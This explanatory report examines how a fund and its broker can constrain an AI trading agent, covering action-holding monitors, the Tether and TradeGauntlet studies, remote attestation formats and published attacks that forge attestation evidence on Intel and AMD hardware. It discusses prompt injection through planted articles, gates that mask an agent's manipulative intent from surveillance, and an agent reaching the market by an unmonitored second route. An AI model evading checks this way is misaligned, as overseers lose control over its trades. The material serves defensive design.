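Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress an action and insert others. They proved that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. The monitor accepts actions without carrying them out, waits until they form a complete and permitted sequence, and then releases them all, much as a database saves either all of a transaction or none of it.

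The fund's gateway could hold each European purchase until the agent has also submitted the matching hedge, then send both orders. If the agent never submitted the hedge, the gateway would never send the purchase. But the hedge may still fail to trade, because somebody else has to take the other side. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this limit, giving the example of a monitor that can't pretend to have sent an email and then wait for the real reply. They also exclude actions whose effect depends on when they happen, which is a serious restriction in trading, since the price may move while the gateway holds the purchase.

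Alternatively, the gateway could insert the hedge itself, since it has the broker key. It would then need code to choose the size and price, and limits on its own orders, and it still could not hedge while the currency market was closed.

A gateway could also alter orders, for example by cutting a $900,000 purchase to the $800,000 that the cap allows. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to output only permitted sequences of actions and to preserve the meaning of sequences that were already permitted. Trimming meets both requirements, since the trimmed order is within the cap and the original was not. But the agent must learn of the change, or it may hedge $900,000 of shares when it owns only $800,000. Refusing the order and giving the reason is usually simpler.

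*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of holding back actions to agents that type commands into a computer. The system, developed mostly at Google DeepMind, runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds its network requests, then makes the effects real only if the policy allows them. It also keeps a label for every file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copying changed the report's label to "sensitive".

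On two benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other. The scope leaves out attacks that work through systems Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no rule about where data may go. A fund could use the same kind of memory to stop an agent from trading a company's shares after the agent has opened a confidential file about a takeover involving that company, even though the order would look the same as one placed before the file was opened.

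### Intent, alerts and what a gate hides

Spoofing, which depends on an intention to cancel, is hard to detect even for a monitor with a perfect memory. The full history of orders helps, but the question is partly whether the agent would have cancelled if, say, a certain news report had never appeared. That is a question about another possible run, so the ban arguably fails Schneider's first condition. (His own example of such a policy is a ban on leaking information, and he doesn't discuss trading.)

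Surveillance programs therefore look for suspicious patterns. Nandi and colleagues wrote four for their TradeGauntlet simulator. The first raises an alert when an account places an unusually large order near the best price, trades in the opposite direction, and then cancels the large order while it is almost entirely unfilled. The second adds up several smaller orders that behave this way, the third detects such orders spread over at least three prices, and the fourth detects self-matches. The researchers say that these patterns do not estimate intent.

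They tested two gates, both with some memory. The per-order gate rejects an order that is more than twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price, that would open a third price level on one side, or that would match the account's own order. The aggregate gate applies the same rules and also caps the total quantity the account can have waiting on each side. Neither gate blocks cancellations, even though cancelling completes the spoofing pattern, because a trader who couldn't cancel would be stuck with every order as the market moved. Instead, the gates can refuse new orders from an account that has recently cancelled over 90% of its orders.

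The language-model experiment had 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In half of them, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. These sessions raised no alerts under any condition, though Haiku completed about 60% of its purchase. The aggregate cap reduced that share by about 5 percentage points. In the other half, the model acted as a market maker, and every alert was a self-match. Haiku caused only three in 240 sessions without a gate. Sonnet caused far more, and the comparison of prompts and programs at the start covers these and the gate's effect on them.

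Sonnet's roughly 15% loss of two-sided trading came from 89 rejections by the aggregate gate, including 63 under the limit on price levels, 16 under the ban on self-matches and only 9 under the aggregate cap. The limit on price levels is meant to prevent a form of manipulation for which Sonnet never triggered an alert, even without a gate, so most of the rejections in these sessions prevented no alerts. Another agent might need that limit, but a fund should know which of its rules are reducing its trading.

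Either gate guaranteed that there would be no self-match alerts, whatever the agents tried to do. The aggregate gate also guarantees that there will be no aggregate alerts, because its limit is below the alert's threshold. If the normal quantity at the best price is 10 lots, for example, the gate lets the account have at most 20 lots waiting on one side, and the alert requires at least 30.

Nandi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let the gate's cap be *m* times the normal quantity and the alert's threshold *k* times the largest normal quantity recorded for the orders in the group. When the gate accepts the last of these orders, the total is at most *m* times the normal quantity at that moment. After that, the orders can only shrink as they trade or get cancelled. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the total never reaches the threshold, so there are no alerts however manipulative the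 agent is.

In a simulated test, a script repeatedly placed six orders of 10 lots at one price, traded the other way and cancelled what was left. It set off the aggregate alert on all 40 price paths both without a gate and with the per-order gate, but on none with the aggregate gate. The script was equally manipulative each time, so to judge the agent rather than the gate, a firm has to look at all the orders the agent tried to place, including those the gate refused.

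TradeGauntlet is a November 2026 preprint by four independent researchers, and its simulated market has only one share and one account under test. Its automated searches also found trading patterns that escaped the conduct alerts, so a lack of alerts would be weak evidence of good conduct even without a gate. The proof about *m* and *k* doesn't depend on the simulated market or the searches, and applies to any firm that uses similar rules for its gate and its surveillance.

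### Similar agents that all stay within their limits

The $5 million cap protects the fund but not the market as a whole. Suppose 400 funds have the same cap and each runs an agent that makes one $500,000 trade after a piece of news. If each agent is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, most of the trades offset each other, and the net amount is typically about $500,000 × √400, or $10 million. If all the agents sell, the net amount is $200 million, even though every fund is still within its limits.

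The agents don't need to agree completely for this to matter. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is *ρ*, the typical net amount for *N* agents trading *q* dollars each is

*q* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about $64 million, over six times the figure for independent agents.

It is reasonable to expect some correlation between agents' trades, because agents may read the same news at the same moment and many of them share a model. Claude powers nine out of ten brokers' agents, according to a Finance Magnates headline. Agents that share a model won't necessarily make the same trades, since their customers have different goals, prompts and holdings. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and the real correlation could be higher or lower.

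The funds' own limits may not slow a rush to sell, and some could make it worse, even if every gateway works as its fund intended. An exposure cap never blocks a fund from selling shares it owns, because selling reduces exposure. If many funds also have a rule to sell after a 5% loss, the first sales may push prices down far enough to trigger the rule at other funds, whose sales push prices down further.

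This is the problem of the two gateways in New York and London on a much larger scale, except that nobody has divided a total in advance. No fund can add up other funds' orders, and a broker can add up only its own customers' orders. An exchange has the orders sent to it, but an order doesn't normally show which model produced it. The tool that does work at this level is a market-wide trading halt, which exchanges and regulators control.

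## How remote attestation shows which software is running

The fund's gateway, ledger and policy engine enforce its limits only while the machine runs the versions that the fund approved. The broker can't inspect that machine, but remote attestation can give it signed evidence of what the machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual names for the participants and messages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9334, which is an informational document and not a standard. In one of its first examples, a bank's system might refuse to transact with another system that hasn't been shown to be in a good state.

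### The exchange, step by step

The machine that has to prove something about itself is the attester. In the running example, this is the fund's trading machine, and the broker is the relying party. The verifier could be an outside service or a program that the broker runs itself. Before the agent starts trading, they go through these steps:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
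2. **Measure.** A protected part of the machine hashes the software and configuration that will do the trading. Many machines do this at startup and store the results, so this step may come first.
3. **Sign.** The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signed message is the evidence.
4. **Appraise.** The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements.
5. **Report.** The verifier signs a result and sends it to the broker.
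6. **Decide.** The broker applies its own rules to the result, then accepts or refuses the agent's orders.

The chip signs the evidence with a private key, and its manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier already has the manufacturer's public key, so it can check the certificate and then use the key in the certificate to check the signature on the evidence. This shows that the chip is genuine, but not whose it is, since anyone can buy the same model, so the broker must also link the machine to the fund's account.

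The nonce prevents the fund from reusing old evidence. Without it, the fund could collect evidence on Monday while the approved build was running, install a different build overnight and send Monday's evidence on Tuesday. A signed timestamp could also prevent this, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have no trustworthy clock. The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the evidence recently, since the measurements may date from startup.

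The evidence also has to be linked to the connection that carries the orders. Otherwise, a machine with the approved build could supply the evidence while another machine does the trading. The IETF draft *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) calls this link "paramount". One way to create it is to include a hash of the connection's public key in the data that the hardware signs.

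Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the fund's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any broker. A fund with two brokers could use the same result for both and keep trading for a while if the verifier went offline. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend this model where freshness matters most, although it reveals to the verifier that the broker deals with the fund.

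Someone also has to supply the reference values. The chip's manufacturer can supply them for its own firmware, but only the people who approved the agent's build can supply them for the agent. If the fund supplies the agent's values and nobody else reviews the build, a match shows the broker only that the fund is running the software it chose. The comparison would still expose tampering by, say, an administrator at the fund's cloud provider.

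### How one register records several components

A computer starts in stages, and each stage can measure the next. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel could measure an application. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

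The measurements often go into a register, a small protected store that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it, using this rule:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the component)

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how this works. To hash two numbers, the machine joins them into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the machine loads three components: the inference software that runs the model (hash 41), the policy file (hash 17) and the system prompt (hash 63).

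| What the machine loads | After the first component | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, policy, prompt (the approved build) | 0041 gives 41 | 4117 gives 43 | 4363 gives **95** |
| Software, prompt, policy | 0041 gives 41 | 4163 gives 89 | 8917 gives **90** |
| Software, edited policy with the hash 52, prompt | 0041 gives 41 | 4152 gives 78 | 7863 gives **06** |

The reference value is 95, so the verifier rejects the other two. The second machine loaded the same files as the first but in a different order, which can matter because a program that starts early may control what happens later. For example, a debugging tool might be harmless if it starts after the policy engine has locked its memory, but could alter the engine if it starts first.

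On the third machine, loading the correct policy file afterwards wouldn't bring the register to 95, because the edited file is already part of the calculation. Only a restart clears the register. An attacker could cheat the toy version by loading a fourth component with the hash 77, since 0677 gives 95. That number is easy to find when there are only 97 possible results. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to make a register reach a chosen value.

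A final value of 06 shows that something is different but not what, so the machine usually also sends a log of the components and their hashes. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the signed value, it can trust the log's entries. It would then find 52 instead of the expected 17, which would show that the policy file had changed. The log doesn't need a separate signature, because altering an entry would change the result.

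### Five kinds of hardware

The hardware determines what the evidence covers and whom the broker has to trust. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or firmware that does the same job. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are processor features that isolate a whole virtual machine from the computer hosting it. AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that customers split off from servers they rent from Amazon Web Services. Nvidia's confidential GPUs, starting with the H100, protect data on the processors that run most large models.

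| Hardware | What the signed measurements cover | Whom or what the broker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, bootloader, kernel and anything else that software reports to the chip | The TPM's maker, the first startup code and the programs that report measurements |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory | AMD and the software inside the virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial memory, plus four registers that software can extend later | Intel and the software inside the virtual machine |
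| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with separate values for its kernel and application | AWS and the software inside the enclave |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | The GPU's identity, firmware and settings | Nvidia and the virtual machine that uses the GPU |

Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so other software has to supply them. It also doesn't isolate programs while they run. An administrator at the fund could let the machine measure the approved agent and then change the agent in memory, and the TPM's registers would stay the same.

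SEV-SNP and TDX make that much harder for anyone outside the virtual machine. Forough and colleagues describe them as well suited to moving an existing agent service into protected hardware without redesigning it, but the broker then has to trust a whole operating system. Intel's older SGX technology protects only selected parts of an application, which leaves less software to trust, but developers have to separate those parts from the rest.

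The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a virtual machine normally loads them after it starts, and the initial measurement on SEV-SNP doesn't include them. The fund can write the expected hash of the weights into the startup software and program it to reject any file with a different hash. Replacing the weights would then require changing the startup software, which would change the initial measurement. On TDX, the software could instead record the hash in one of the extra registers as it loads the file.

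With Nitro Enclaves, AWS runs the cloud, builds the isolation and signs the evidence, so anyone relying on that evidence has to trust AWS. This may be fine for a broker that is worried about the fund's staff. AWS designed enclaves around ordinary processor cores and memory, so they are better suited to running a policy engine than a large model.

A confidential GPU protects the weights and the model's intermediate results once they leave the main processor. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) explains that a protected virtual machine can trust an attached GPU only if the GPU provides evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration. That evidence doesn't identify the model, so software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU. The broker needs evidence about both the GPU and the model.

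### What to measure in an AI agent

For an AI agent, the fund needs to measure six components, and some are easy to overlook.

| Component | What a change could do | When it tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that determine the model's responses | Alter almost any decision | When the fund adopts a new model |
| Adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model | Make the agent trade more aggressively, with the main weights unchanged | When the fund retrains it |
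| System prompt | Remove an instruction to avoid thinly traded shares | Often, because anyone can edit text |
| Tool definitions | Lead the model to misunderstand what a tool does | When a broker or other supplier updates its tools |
| Policy file | Raise the order cap | When the fund changes its limits |
| Inference software | Change how the program picks words from the model's output, or send orders by another route | With each software or security update |

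Mihalcea and colleagues observe that an agent's choice of model, enabled tools and prompt template can change while the program stays the same, and usually change more often than the underlying platform. If the fund combined everything into one measurement, each prompt edit would require a new reference value for the whole agent, but if it measured each component separately, only the prompt's value would need updating. The verifier could also apply different rules to each component, such as requiring an exact match for the policy file but accepting any of three approved versions of the inference software.

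Some components need preparation before they have a stable hash. A system prompt that contains today's date would have a different hash every day, so the fund should measure the template and let the program fill in the date. Agents that use MCP normally fetch tool definitions from the broker's server when they connect. If the broker rewords a description, the model receives different instructions even though nobody at the fund has changed a file. The fund could keep a copy of the definitions it tested and have the program stop if the server sends anything else.

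Weights raise a similar problem, because different machines may arrange the same numbers differently in memory. An IETF draft by Messous (2026) recommends hashing the model file itself. A compressed copy would then count as a different model, which is sensible because compression can change the model's responses.

The reliability of attestation also depends on which component reports the measurement, because an edited agent could report the approved hash instead of its own. In Messous's design, the hardware measures the trusted execution environment, and software in that environment measures the model and the policy configuration.

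Prices, news, current exposure and any notes the agent saves for later sessions change too quickly to have reference values, although the notes can influence its trades as much as the prompt does. For configuration that can change during the day, the broker can ask for new evidence at important moments. In an example from Mihalcea and colleagues, an agent must provide fresh evidence before a service authorises a high-privilege action. For the fund, such an action could be any order above $500,000.

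### Models behind a provider's interface

Many agents send each prompt over the internet to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The fund's hardware can measure the program that sends the prompt, along with the prompt template, tool definitions and policy file, but it has no access to the model's weights. This applies to agents that use Claude, for example, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

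The fund could still prove that its attested program requested a specific version of the model and checked that it was connected to the provider's real server. But the server's certificate identifies only the company, and the provider's software writes the model name in the response. If the provider replaced the weights and kept the name, the fund's evidence would be the same.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), a later version of Messous's draft, recommends that evidence for proprietary models behind a cloud interface include a model identifier that the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. The broker can then see which model the provider vouches for, but still has to rely on the provider's word.

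Stronger evidence has to come from the provider's own hardware. In attested inference, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment and gives customers evidence of the software that handles their requests. The provider doesn't have to reveal its weights, because a hash is enough to identify them. However, a large provider may spread requests over thousands of machines, and customers need evidence for the machine that handles theirs.

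Some AI services already used remote attestation by 2025. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, Apple devices send requests only to servers whose software measurements appear in a public log. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sold attested access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is unclear whether any large provider of proprietary models offered attested access through its ordinary interface by late 2026.

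A fund considering such a service should ask exactly what the provider measures. Providers mainly promise privacy, and they can prove that their software doesn't store customers' prompts without proving which weights produced an answer. The fund could measure the weights directly by running an open-weight model on its own confidential GPUs, though it might have to accept a less capable model. If neither option is practical, the fund can still attest its gateway and policy engine, which enforce the dollar caps whichever model the agent uses.

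### The Entity Attestation Token

Chips from different manufacturers produce evidence in different formats. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format. The IETF published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of its standards track. A token is a signed set of claims, each with a name and a value. It can carry either the hardware's evidence or the verifier's result.

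After someone has edited the fund's prompt, the claims in the verifier's result might look like this:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Zt0mXw4LkB9sVd",
  "swname": "fund-agent",
  "measres": [["fund-build", [
    ["model-weights",      "success"],
    ["adapter",            "success"],
    ["system-prompt",      "fail"],
    ["tool-definitions",   "success"],
    ["policy-file",        "success"],
    ["inference-software", "success"]
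  ]]]
}
```

The names of the six components are invented, but the structure follows the standard. Besides "success" and "fail", a comparison can have the result "not-run" or "absent". A careful broker would treat both as failures, because otherwise the fund could avoid a mismatch by leaving out a measurement.

The broker can grant partial access. Lundblade and colleagues mention partial trust, such as allowing a monetary transaction only up to a limit. For example, a broker could accept orders up to $1 million from the approved build but only up to $50,000 from an older build that it hasn't yet rejected.

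A valid token can prove very little. The standard doesn't require any particular claim, and by default programs must ignore claims they don't understand. The standard's simplest example identifies the software only by name and version, with no hash. The standard also sets no minimum level of security, so a program could protect its signing key with ordinary software instead of special hardware. The broker therefore has to specify which claims it needs and which manufacturers' keys it accepts.

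A document called a profile can specify such choices for a particular use, including the required claims and the cryptographic algorithms. A token can also contain submodules, which are separate sets of claims about parts of a system. An agent with two models could have a submodule for each, and each submodule could have its own signature. Submodules don't inherit claims from the token that contains them, so a claim that debugging is off for the whole machine doesn't establish that it is off for the part running the agent.

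### Draft profiles for AI agents

RFC 9711 defines no claims specifically for AI models, but several people have proposed some in Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after at most six months unless its authors replace it. Publication as a draft doesn't mean the IETF has approved the contents.

Messous and colleagues propose claims for a model's identifier, a hash of its weights and architecture, a hash of the policy on what inputs it may receive, and the services it may call. The second version of their proposal, dated 23 February 2026, was due to expire on 27 August. It has no claim for system prompts or tool definitions, though Messous and colleagues say a future version could cover them. Under these claims alone, the fund's agent with the edited prompt would pass, because its model hasn't changed.

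The proposed claims also differ in how much a machine can verify. Software can calculate a hash of the weights, but it can't work out from a model file which data the developer trained the model on or who owns the agent. A signature on the draft's claims about training data and ownership shows only who made those claims. A list of permitted services doesn't stop the agent from calling others unless an enforcement point applies the list.

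Other drafts deal with individual outputs and actions. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that links a model's identity to hashes of its input and output and to hardware attestation information. The draft's second version (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) lists fields for the policy version and a sequence number. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes linking evidence about the machine to a signed record of an agent's action, the authority for that action and its outcome. Sokolov's sixth revision is dated 31 August 2026 and expires in March 2027.

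The IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* would have added claims about what an agent can do, but the draft is no longer active. The IETF's attestation working group has been developing a general format for describing a "measured component", according to its list of *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. That format could suit prompts and adapters as well as ordinary software. RFC 9711 also permits private claims, so a fund and its broker could agree on names for the six measurements without waiting for a profile, though another broker's verifier wouldn't recognise them.

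## What attestation cannot show and how it has been broken

If all six components of the fund's agent match their reference values and the hardware's signature is valid, the broker knows which files the machine loaded, but not whether they produce sensible trades or whether anything has changed since. Even that knowledge relies on the hardware being secure, and since 2025 researchers have forged attestation evidence on both Intel and AMD processors.

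### Known software can still behave badly

A hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. If the approved prompt tells the agent to buy any permitted share that falls 2% in a day, and the whole market falls for a week, the agent will keep buying until it reaches the exposure cap, and its measurements will match the approved values the whole time.

Inspecting the measured files doesn't show how the agent will trade, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its weights. The same weights and prompt can also produce different trades, because inference software often chooses words partly at random and the agent keeps receiving new prices and news.

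Hashes also don't expose prompt injection, since a planted article containing an attacker's instructions changes none of the measured files. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hijacked authorized agent", which follows such instructions while using a legitimate user's credentials and permissions.

If an independent tester ran the approved build through a thousand simulated trading days, a match means the broker can be confident that the results describe the build now trading and not last month's version. How useful those results are depends on how closely the simulated days resemble real ones.

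### Evidence that has gone out of date

Suppose the fund's machine measures its software at 8:00, and at 11:00 an attacker uses a bug in the inference software to raise the exposure cap held in memory. At noon the verifier sends a new nonce. The hardware signs it together with the measurements from 8:00, which all match the expected values. The verifier therefore receives a new signature on four-hour-old measurements that don't reflect the raised cap.

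Protected hardware doesn't always prevent such changes. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany found that someone who controls the host server could run code inside a protected virtual machine, according to the security news site The Hacker News (*New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). A measurement taken when the machine launched would stay the same. AMD released updates to the processors' microcode, their lowest-level built-in instructions, in July and October 2025, before the researchers published in January 2026.

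Asking for evidence every minute wouldn't have helped the broker detect the 11:00 attack. Frequent requests help when somebody restarts the machine with different software, because a restart produces new measurements. The fund needs other precautions against changes in memory, such as running a small policy engine that can't load new code and restarting it every morning.

Linking the evidence to the connection that carries the orders is also hard. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, that tested seven ways of making this link. None prevented relay attacks, in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The protocol checks a server's software but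 not its location, so a broker would be wise to check separately that the evidence comes from a machine it knows.

### What lies outside the measurement

An attested policy engine can still receive false data from a machine that nobody measures. For example, if the fund keeps its positions in an ordinary database, an employee could lower the recorded exposure so that the engine approves purchases that exceed the cap.

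In the typical arrangement that Forough and colleagues describe, the attested virtual machine contains the agent, its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its tools. Attestation covers external storage, outside services and the tools themselves only partly or not at all. For a trading agent, that leaves out the market data feed, the news service and the broker's tool server. The fund could move its position ledger inside the attested boundary, but it can't measure a news agency's computers.

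An AI system could also bypass its limits if it had a second route to the market, such as a website login or an old API key. The broker can block such routes on its own platform by accepting orders for the account only over attested connections, but it can't stop the system from trading through an account at another broker.

Forough and colleagues also stress that evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret it. A broker learns little from six matching hashes if it doesn't know what the software behind them does, and the fund may not want to reveal its prompt or strategy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to attest something more informative than a hash.

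### Attesting properties or behaviour

In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, which Li and colleagues say covers higher-level properties than simple code measurement. The hardware attests a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs, and the virtual machine checks properties of the program inside it. For example, a broker could ask whether the trading program can connect to anything except the gateway. The fund could then update the program without a new reference value, as long as the answer stayed the same.

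The broker has to trust the virtual machine to analyse the program correctly. The method also works better for code than for models, because no known analysis of a model's weights could establish that the agent will never act on a planted article.

In property-based attestation, an independent certifier instead examines a build and signs a certificate stating that it has a certain property, such as enforcing a $5 million exposure cap. The broker checks that the running build has a valid certificate. Some designs let the broker do this without learning the build's hash, which could keep the fund's prompt private. But the broker has to trust the certifier's competence and independence, and the certifier has to withdraw certificates promptly when it learns of a fault. If the property concerns how a model behaves, the certifier can do little more than test the model.

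Li and colleagues built AEGIS to attest what an agent does while it runs. They designed it for shared computing clusters, where researchers' agents analyse data and run simulations. Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that its task requires. Software on each computer records the agent's activity and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the agent strays from its profile, the cluster can slow it down, cut off its storage, suspend it, or end its job and revoke its credentials.

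In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection typically took half a second, and the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by then. With a report every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. In separate controlled tests, AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but removing any one of four specialised checks let one of the four attacks through. Detecting every attack therefore depended partly on already having a suitable check for each one.

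The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example would send $3 million of orders in half a second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS detects violations after they begin and that it can't detect anything the profile doesn't forbid. Like ActPlane, it probably couldn't read the size of an encrypted order.

AEGIS requires trust in the operating system's kernel, the cluster's scheduler and the program that collects the records. That trust is reasonable when the cluster's owner is monitoring other people's agents, but a fund that controls its own machine could alter the collector and report perfect behaviour. A broker would therefore need the hardware to attest the kernel and the collector before trusting the records. The broker would again be relying on hashes, though of software that changes less often than the agent.

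### Attacks through the memory bus

A trusted execution environment encrypts its data before sending it over the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory modules. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that chipmakers weakened this protection when they moved from PCs to servers. Intel's earlier design could encrypt 512 MB. Newer designs handle up to 1 TB, but they no longer guarantee that memory is unaltered or stop an attacker from replaying old data.

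Since 2025, researchers have exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the Battering RAM attack, says the attack's module costs less than €50. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts. The table also includes WireTap, an earlier attack that Intel (2025) describes in its reply to TEE.fail. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

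| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 | Secrecy of memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the host's software | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Secrecy of memory and, on Intel, the authenticity of evidence |
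| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the host's software | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Integrity of memory and, on TDX, the authenticity of the launch measurement |

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully trusted Intel machine (status "UpToDate"), which let them sign any measurement on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running their workload without any hardware protection, by presenting evidence from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own.

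De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to give their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's software then produced a valid report for it. This worked even in TDX's stronger protection mode. They could also read another customer's virtual machine, but they showed this only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

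Neither AMD nor Intel treats these findings as faults to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel also considers them out of scope, and SC Media reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

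### Attacks by whoever controls the host

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that in April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in SEV-SNP that gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

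AMD's update didn't end software-only attacks. *Mior* (2026) presents another with similar results, which became public in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it exploits a separate flaw and requires control of both the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). The researchers tested it on one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

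Skyfall, published the same week, lets a malicious host read secrets inside a virtual machine but not forge the machine's attestation evidence. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. A fund that keeps its broker key in such a machine could have it stolen in a similar way.

AMD responded differently to these attacks because it designed SEV-SNP to withstand malicious host software. It lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Mior therefore became public before every server owner could install the fix.

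### When the fund owns the server

How much these attacks matter depends on who is providing evidence to whom. If the fund rents a protected virtual machine and wants evidence about its cloud provider, the potential attacker is one of the provider's employees, who would have to find the right server and risk prosecution. If the fund runs its own server and sends evidence to a broker or supervisor, the potential attacker is the fund itself, which has unlimited physical access to the server, controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and could profit directly from exceeding its limits.

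Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, a financial system in the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet uses TDX so that users don't have to trust the operators who assemble their transactions into blocks. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

In the running example, a fund that had extracted a signing key could raise its own exposure cap to $50 million and keep sending the broker the measurement of the approved policy. The broker's separate checks under Rule 15c3-5 would still limit the orders, but the broker would no longer know which model, prompt or internal policy the fund was using. A supervisor that doesn't check orders itself would have only the forged attestation to rely on. The setup is especially vulnerable when the broker's own policy engine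 runs at the fund's premises, because the attested engine is then the broker's check.

A fund with millions to trade can afford the parts, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs. The attack still takes considerable skill, and a fund caught forging hardware evidence couldn't call it a mistake, as an employee who edited a prompt could. Evidence from a fund's own server is therefore still useful for detecting mistakes and unauthorised edits, but a broker shouldn't depend on it to stop deliberate fraud.

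### Taking the hardware out of the fund's hands

The most direct remedy is to have someone else run the machine. A fund that rents an ordinary virtual machine from a cloud provider can't reach the memory modules, the hypervisor or the BIOS, so it would need the provider's help to carry out these attacks. But it could still buy a second server, extract a signing key from it and send forged evidence from its own office. So the broker also has to know which machine the evidence comes from.

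Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is. Some verify that it is in a secure cloud, and others keep a list of processors they know to be in secure places and accept only those. A key from any other processor is then useless. The list is only as reliable as the security of those places, so whoever keeps it has to remove any processor that leaves.

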